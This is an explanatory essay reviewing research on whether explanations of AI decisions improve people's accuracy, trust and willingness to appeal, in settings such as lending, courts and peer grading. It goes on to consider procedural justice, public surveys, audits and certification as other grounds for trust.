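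Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found a weakness in earlier studies that had favoured explanations. The AI in those studies was much better at the task than the participants. In one, people working alone recognised fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores, even if it didn't help them judge when the AI was right.

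Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlighting on the words that most influenced the answer.

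On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. People who also saw an explanation of the answer were right 88% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations written by a person did not significantly improve accuracy either.

On the beer reviews and the law school questions, the explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the answer was wrong, perhaps because most of the AI's mistakes were easy to spot.

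An invented example shows how such effects can cancel out. Suppose a loan officer gets 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Without explanations, she accepts 72 of the right ones and overrules 12 of the wrong ones, for 84 correct decisions. With explanations, she accepts 76 of the right ones but overrules only 8 of the wrong ones, for the same total. The lender's accuracy hasn't changed, but four applicants now suffer a mistake that she would otherwise have caught.

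### Newer evidence on reliance

A more recent review, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), combined the results of such experiments from 27 articles. People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people who had no help by about half a standard deviation, but that figure includes the benefit of the advice itself. Adding explanations to the advice improved performance by only 0.09 of a standard deviation. If scores on a task typically vary by 10 percentage points, that is a gain of less than one point.

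Even this small gain may be an overestimate. It was 0.05 in the studies Haag judged least prone to bias, which could have been due to chance, compared with 0.28 in those judged most prone. Haag also found no reliable difference between counterfactuals, comparisons with similar cases, and charts or highlights of the facts that mattered most. The analysis measured only accuracy, so it can't show whether explanations left some people worse off, as in the loan officer's case.

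Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined 74 studies from a 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people with AI advice did worse on average than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any participants the correct answer after each case.

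This feedback seemed to matter a great deal. Participants who got explanations but no feedback fell short of the better of the two by 0.31 standard deviations. Those who also got feedback beat it by 0.30, although that estimate is so uncertain that there may have been no gain. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to get feedback, so something else may explain the difference. Feedback is also not always enough. Bansal and colleagues told participants after each answer whether they were right, and explanations still made little difference overall.

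Feedback probably helps because someone who learns that the AI was wrong can look back at its explanation and see what she should have noticed. But lenders get little such feedback, and it comes late. If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations may be least useful to officials in fields such as lending and bail, where people have often demanded them.

An explanation can help without feedback if it makes the advice easy to check. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with an AI's help. When the mazes were hard, people followed wrong advice less often if the AI also marked its route, because checking a marked route is quicker than finding one. A loan officer can likewise check a recorded income against a payslip, but she can't use a chart of Shapley values to check whether the applicant will repay.

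### Whether explanations make people accept decisions

A decision-subject has more at stake than a user and usually less information. In *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec studied 103 people whose classmates in an online course graded their essays. Software then adjusted the grades to correct for harsh, lenient or unreliable graders. The grades counted towards a certificate.

Kizilcec randomly varied what learners saw. One group saw only the final grade. A second group saw the grade and a short explanation of how the software had adjusted it. A third group saw the explanation, the classmates' original grades and the adjustments. All learners then answered questions that Kizilcec combined into a trust score from 0 to 6.

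| What learners saw | Average trust if the grade was lower than expected | Average trust if it was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Final grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Final grade, explanation, original grades and adjustments | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among learners who saw only a grade, those who were disappointed trusted the system much less than the others. This gap disappeared when learners also saw an explanation, but returned when they saw the original grades as well. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures may have confused people or drawn their attention back to the bad result. The exact averages are uncertain because so few learners were divided among six groups.

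The experiment did not test whether the grades deserved trust. A learner who wanted to challenge her grade would have needed to see the original grades from her classmates, because one careless classmate might have lowered hers. Yet disappointed learners trusted the system least when they could see those original grades, and most when they were told only that the software corrected for bias, a claim they couldn't check.

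A company that chose explanations by how much trust they produced might therefore give people less evidence. It could do this without lying, just as a lender can pick whichever accurate explanation suits it best. O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lecture, *Trust and Transparency*, that transparency can improve trust but can also create more ways to deceive the public.

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin studied a higher-stakes decision, asking 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the assistance of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release of November 2026, gives the results.

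On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 among participants who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation. Every group still leaned slightly towards appealing, since the midpoint of a seven-point scale is 4.

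### Whether fewer appeals are a gain

The press release suggests that explanations can strengthen the perceived legitimacy of court decisions. But a fall in appeals is good only if most of the people who decide not to appeal had received correct rulings. Suppose a court rules against 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 60% of each group would appeal. If explanations cut that share to 45% in both groups, the court avoids 135 appeals against correct rulings, but 15 more people accept wrong rulings they would otherwise have challenged.

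The Dublin figures don't separate right rulings from wrong ones. Researchers could do so by asking people to imagine one of two cases, identical except that in one the court relied on a false fact. A good explanation should discourage appeals less in the case with the false fact. Current explanations may not pass this test. When State and colleagues showed legal experts explanations of a bank's decisions, the experts gave much the same answers whether or not the model's prediction was correct.

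The harm from discouraging appeals depends on how often people already appeal. Patients and doctors appealed only about one in nine of the Medicare Advantage refusals described earlier, and insurers at least partly reversed most of the refusals that were appealed. If explanations had persuaded some of those patients not to appeal, more people would probably have gone without treatment that their insurer should have covered.

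An explanation may also affect trust whatever it contains. In a 2019 experiment with 30 people, Malin Eiband and colleagues found that empty explanations of a nutrition program's advice could produce about as much trust as real ones. The study was very small, but it suggests that courts could usefully compare litigants who read an empty explanation of a ruling with those who read a real one. If both groups trusted the ruling equally, their trust would be weak evidence of the explanation's quality.

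People who imagine losing a case may also react differently from those who have lost one. A parent who has just lost custody of a child, for example, may find an explanation less reassuring than a survey participant does. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations of AI in the justice system, found no study of how AI had affected people whose own cases involved it in a UK justice setting. It concluded that evaluations measure efficiency and task performance much more often than fairness or people's experience.

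### Being heard

The Dublin researchers think explanations increased trust mainly by making people feel respected, which they estimate accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanation and trust. The evidence for that estimate is weaker than the evidence that explanations increased trust, because the researchers assigned explanations to some participants but couldn't assign feelings of respect.

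Their result fits decades of research on *procedural justice*, people's sense that a process was fair, whatever its result. The psychologist Tom Tyler did much of the best-known work. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about their dealings with the police and courts, and about half of them again a year later. How legitimate they considered the authorities depended more on whether they thought the process was fair than on whether they got the result they wanted.

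Tyler's later work emphasises four parts of a fair process. People want a chance to tell their side, a neutral decision based on facts, respectful treatment, and signs that the authority is trying to do the right thing. An explanation can show that a decision was neutral, and sending one may show respect, but it doesn't give people a chance to tell their side.

An experiment that Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published in 1990 shows how much people value the chance to give their opinion. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set a target for their task, some could give it only afterwards, when it made no difference, and others couldn't give it at all. Students who spoke beforehand thought the process was the fairest, but those who spoke too late still thought it was fairer than those who never spoke did.

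People can feel heard by an institution that ignores them. A hearing that changes nothing, like an empty explanation, may create undeserved trust in the institution. Records of how often hearings changed the result might reveal this problem, but surveys of litigants' satisfaction would not.

Procedural justice also matters for decisions that a machine makes alone. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered a court with an AI judge less fair than one with a human judge. The gap narrowed when the litigant got a hearing before the AI and when its decisions were easier to interpret. People favored the human judge mostly because they expected a person to be more accurate and thorough, and less because they doubted that an AI would let people have their say. Good evidence of accuracy might therefore raise confidence in an AI judge as much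 as an explanation would.

A real hearing can also give the decision-maker new information, such as the refused loan applicant's true income. If the lender instead sent her a polite explanation of how its model works, she might trust the lender more and accept a refusal based on a false income figure.

### What people say they want

People strongly support explanations in surveys and public discussions, but their support depends on what they would have to give up. In 2022 Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues reported seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants preferred systems that people could understand, however accurate the system was and whether it decided alone or only advised. They thought interpretability mattered most when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they put accuracy first, especially in those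 same circumstances.

In 2019, two British citizens' juries, each made up of 18 members of the public, spent five days weighing accuracy against explanation in AI. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues published the results in 2021. The jurors compared three systems, of which the more accurate ones could explain less. They favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy in recruitment and criminal justice.

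The jurors' reasons help explain this pattern. They thought explanations would help people learn how to improve their prospects and make bias easier to find and correct. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation when she applies again, while a patient who may be having a stroke mainly needs the right diagnosis quickly. Findings about medicine are therefore weak evidence of what people want from a bank or an employer.

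Both projects also asked people to choose between accuracy and explanation, but lenders often don't have to, since interpretable models can be about as accurate with financial data. Participants could also take the stated accuracy for granted, which a lender's customers can't. The results therefore support using an opaque model only when there is evidence beyond the company's word that it makes better decisions.

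The University of Melbourne and KPMG, a professional services firm, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues reported that 46% were willing to trust AI systems. More than four in five said they would be more willing to trust a system with assurances such as reliability monitoring, human oversight and independent checks. An organization can provide all of these without explaining why a system made a particular decision.

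People can't tell from such averages where they should place their trust. O'Neill makes this point about a 2007 British poll in which 90% of people said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. Someone could generally trust doctors and still have good reason to distrust her own. Similarly, a lender's customer needs to know about that lender, which she can't learn from the share of people who trust AI.

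### What people know and do

In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority published a survey of how much residents know about automated decisions, according to the trade publication PPC Land. A research firm had surveyed 1,480 people a year earlier. Only 15% of those invited completed the questionnaire, so people interested in the subject may have been more likely to take part.

In one of the survey's scenarios, which closely resembles the refused loan, a man waits years for social housing but is never invited to a viewing, although people in a similar position are. The authority based this on the real case of Jason, who was excluded by software because his income had been miscalculated. He found out by requesting his data. Only 36% of respondents thought an algorithm was probably behind such a problem, so the others might never think to ask for an algorithm's decision to be explained.

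People also misunderstood their rights. While 81% knew they could have their data corrected or deleted, 37% didn't know about the right to human involvement in important automated decisions. The researchers included an invented right "not to be treated by a computer", and 37% believed it was real. In focus groups, even people who said they understood how algorithms use personal data had only a general idea of it.

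About 19% of respondents said an organisation had made a decision against them without being able to explain why. Of these, 44% complained to the organisation and 5% went to the data protection authority, while 39% made no complaint. Among those who didn't complain, 31% didn't know that they could and 27% didn't know where or how. A better explanation of the decision would have solved these problems only if it also told them where to complain. Another 18% thought complaining was pointless, and they might have been more persuaded by evidence that complaints succeed.

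People's opinions of AI can also differ from how they use it. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, 70% of people who had the best explanations of the beer reviews said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. The group with explanations was not significantly more accurate. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the simpler formula said they were slightly more confident in the model, but followed it no more closely.

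A similar gap appears at work. In the international survey, fewer than half of people said they were willing to trust AI, but about two-thirds of employees who used it said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy. They may have been short of time or doing tasks that didn't matter much, but in either case, low stated trust doesn't guarantee careful use.

Giving people a little control over a system may change their behaviour more than explaining it to them does. In a 2018 paper, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast students' test scores and let them choose whether to use a model. About a third chose it when they couldn't change its forecasts, and about three-quarters did when they could adjust them by a few points. Participants could earn money for accuracy, so the result may not apply to people who have been refused a loan or lost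 a court case. But it gives institutions another reason to let people challenge decisions.

Explanations can also change behaviour in ways an institution doesn't want. *From Opacity to Transparency*, a study of AI in job assessments, points out that more openness may reduce candidates' stress but also encourage opportunism. If candidates use what they learn to game the software, their scores may become less reliable.

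### Other grounds for confidence

Most people use indirect evidence to decide what to trust. O'Neill notes that shoppers who know little about computers can still judge a brand name and a guarantee. She thinks systems of accountability should help people judge institutions in a similar way, by providing evidence of honesty, competence and reliability. Their other purpose is to give institutions a reason to behave well, and a system can serve one purpose without serving the other.

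O'Neill argues that medical consent forms protect doctors from liability but are often too complex for patients to understand. The doctors may deserve trust, but the forms don't help anyone see that. Exam league tables are easier to read, but some of them count a high grade the same in every subject, and schools may then work to improve their ranking instead of their teaching.

Audits of AI systems can be too technical for the public to understand or too vague to judge. Most job applicants can't make much use of a table of impact ratios. If they are told only that a tool "passed its audit", they don't learn who chose the data or what the auditor tested. New York's audits also gave employers little reason to improve. An audit would give people more reason to trust a tool if an outsider chose the test cases and published a short account of the tool's failures as well as its average performance.

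Certification turns such evidence into a simple yes or no. A buyer doesn't need to understand a toaster's wiring if a competent body has tested it. But a certificate can mislead people if it is too easy to get. In a 2011 paper, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites displaying a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman blamed weak checks, which made the seal attractive to sites that had trouble earning trust in other ways. An AI certificate could have the same problem if the certifier depends on fees from the companies it approves and rarely rejects one.

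Participants in the Dutch focus groups thought people should remain in charge of important decisions, although many hadn't known they had a right to human review. But a promise of human review is weak evidence that people are in charge if the reviewer nearly always agrees with the software. A lender could support the promise by publishing how many refusals its staff reviewed, how many they reversed and how long the reviews took.

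People can understand a published record of corrected errors without knowing anything about models. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' complaints about financial firms, already publishes something similar. It regularly reports how many complaints it receives about individual firms and how often it sides with the customer. These figures cover much more than automated decisions, but they show that a public body can produce a record of this kind without revealing how a firm's software works.

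Such a record is still easy to misread. Suppose two lenders each receive 400 complaints about refused loans, and the first reverses 200 decisions while the second reverses 20. The second lender may make fewer mistakes, or it may refuse to admit them. The record also leaves out everyone who didn't know how to complain, and the Dutch survey suggests there are many such people.

An outside examiner could settle much of the doubt by checking a random sample of refusals that nobody had challenged. If she contacted 500 applicants from each lender and found serious errors in 10 of the first lender's files and 50 of the second's, the public would have good reason to trust the first more. The check would catch wrong figures in the sampled files, and the lender could then reconsider those refusals, but it would miss people whom a model had misjudged from accurate data.
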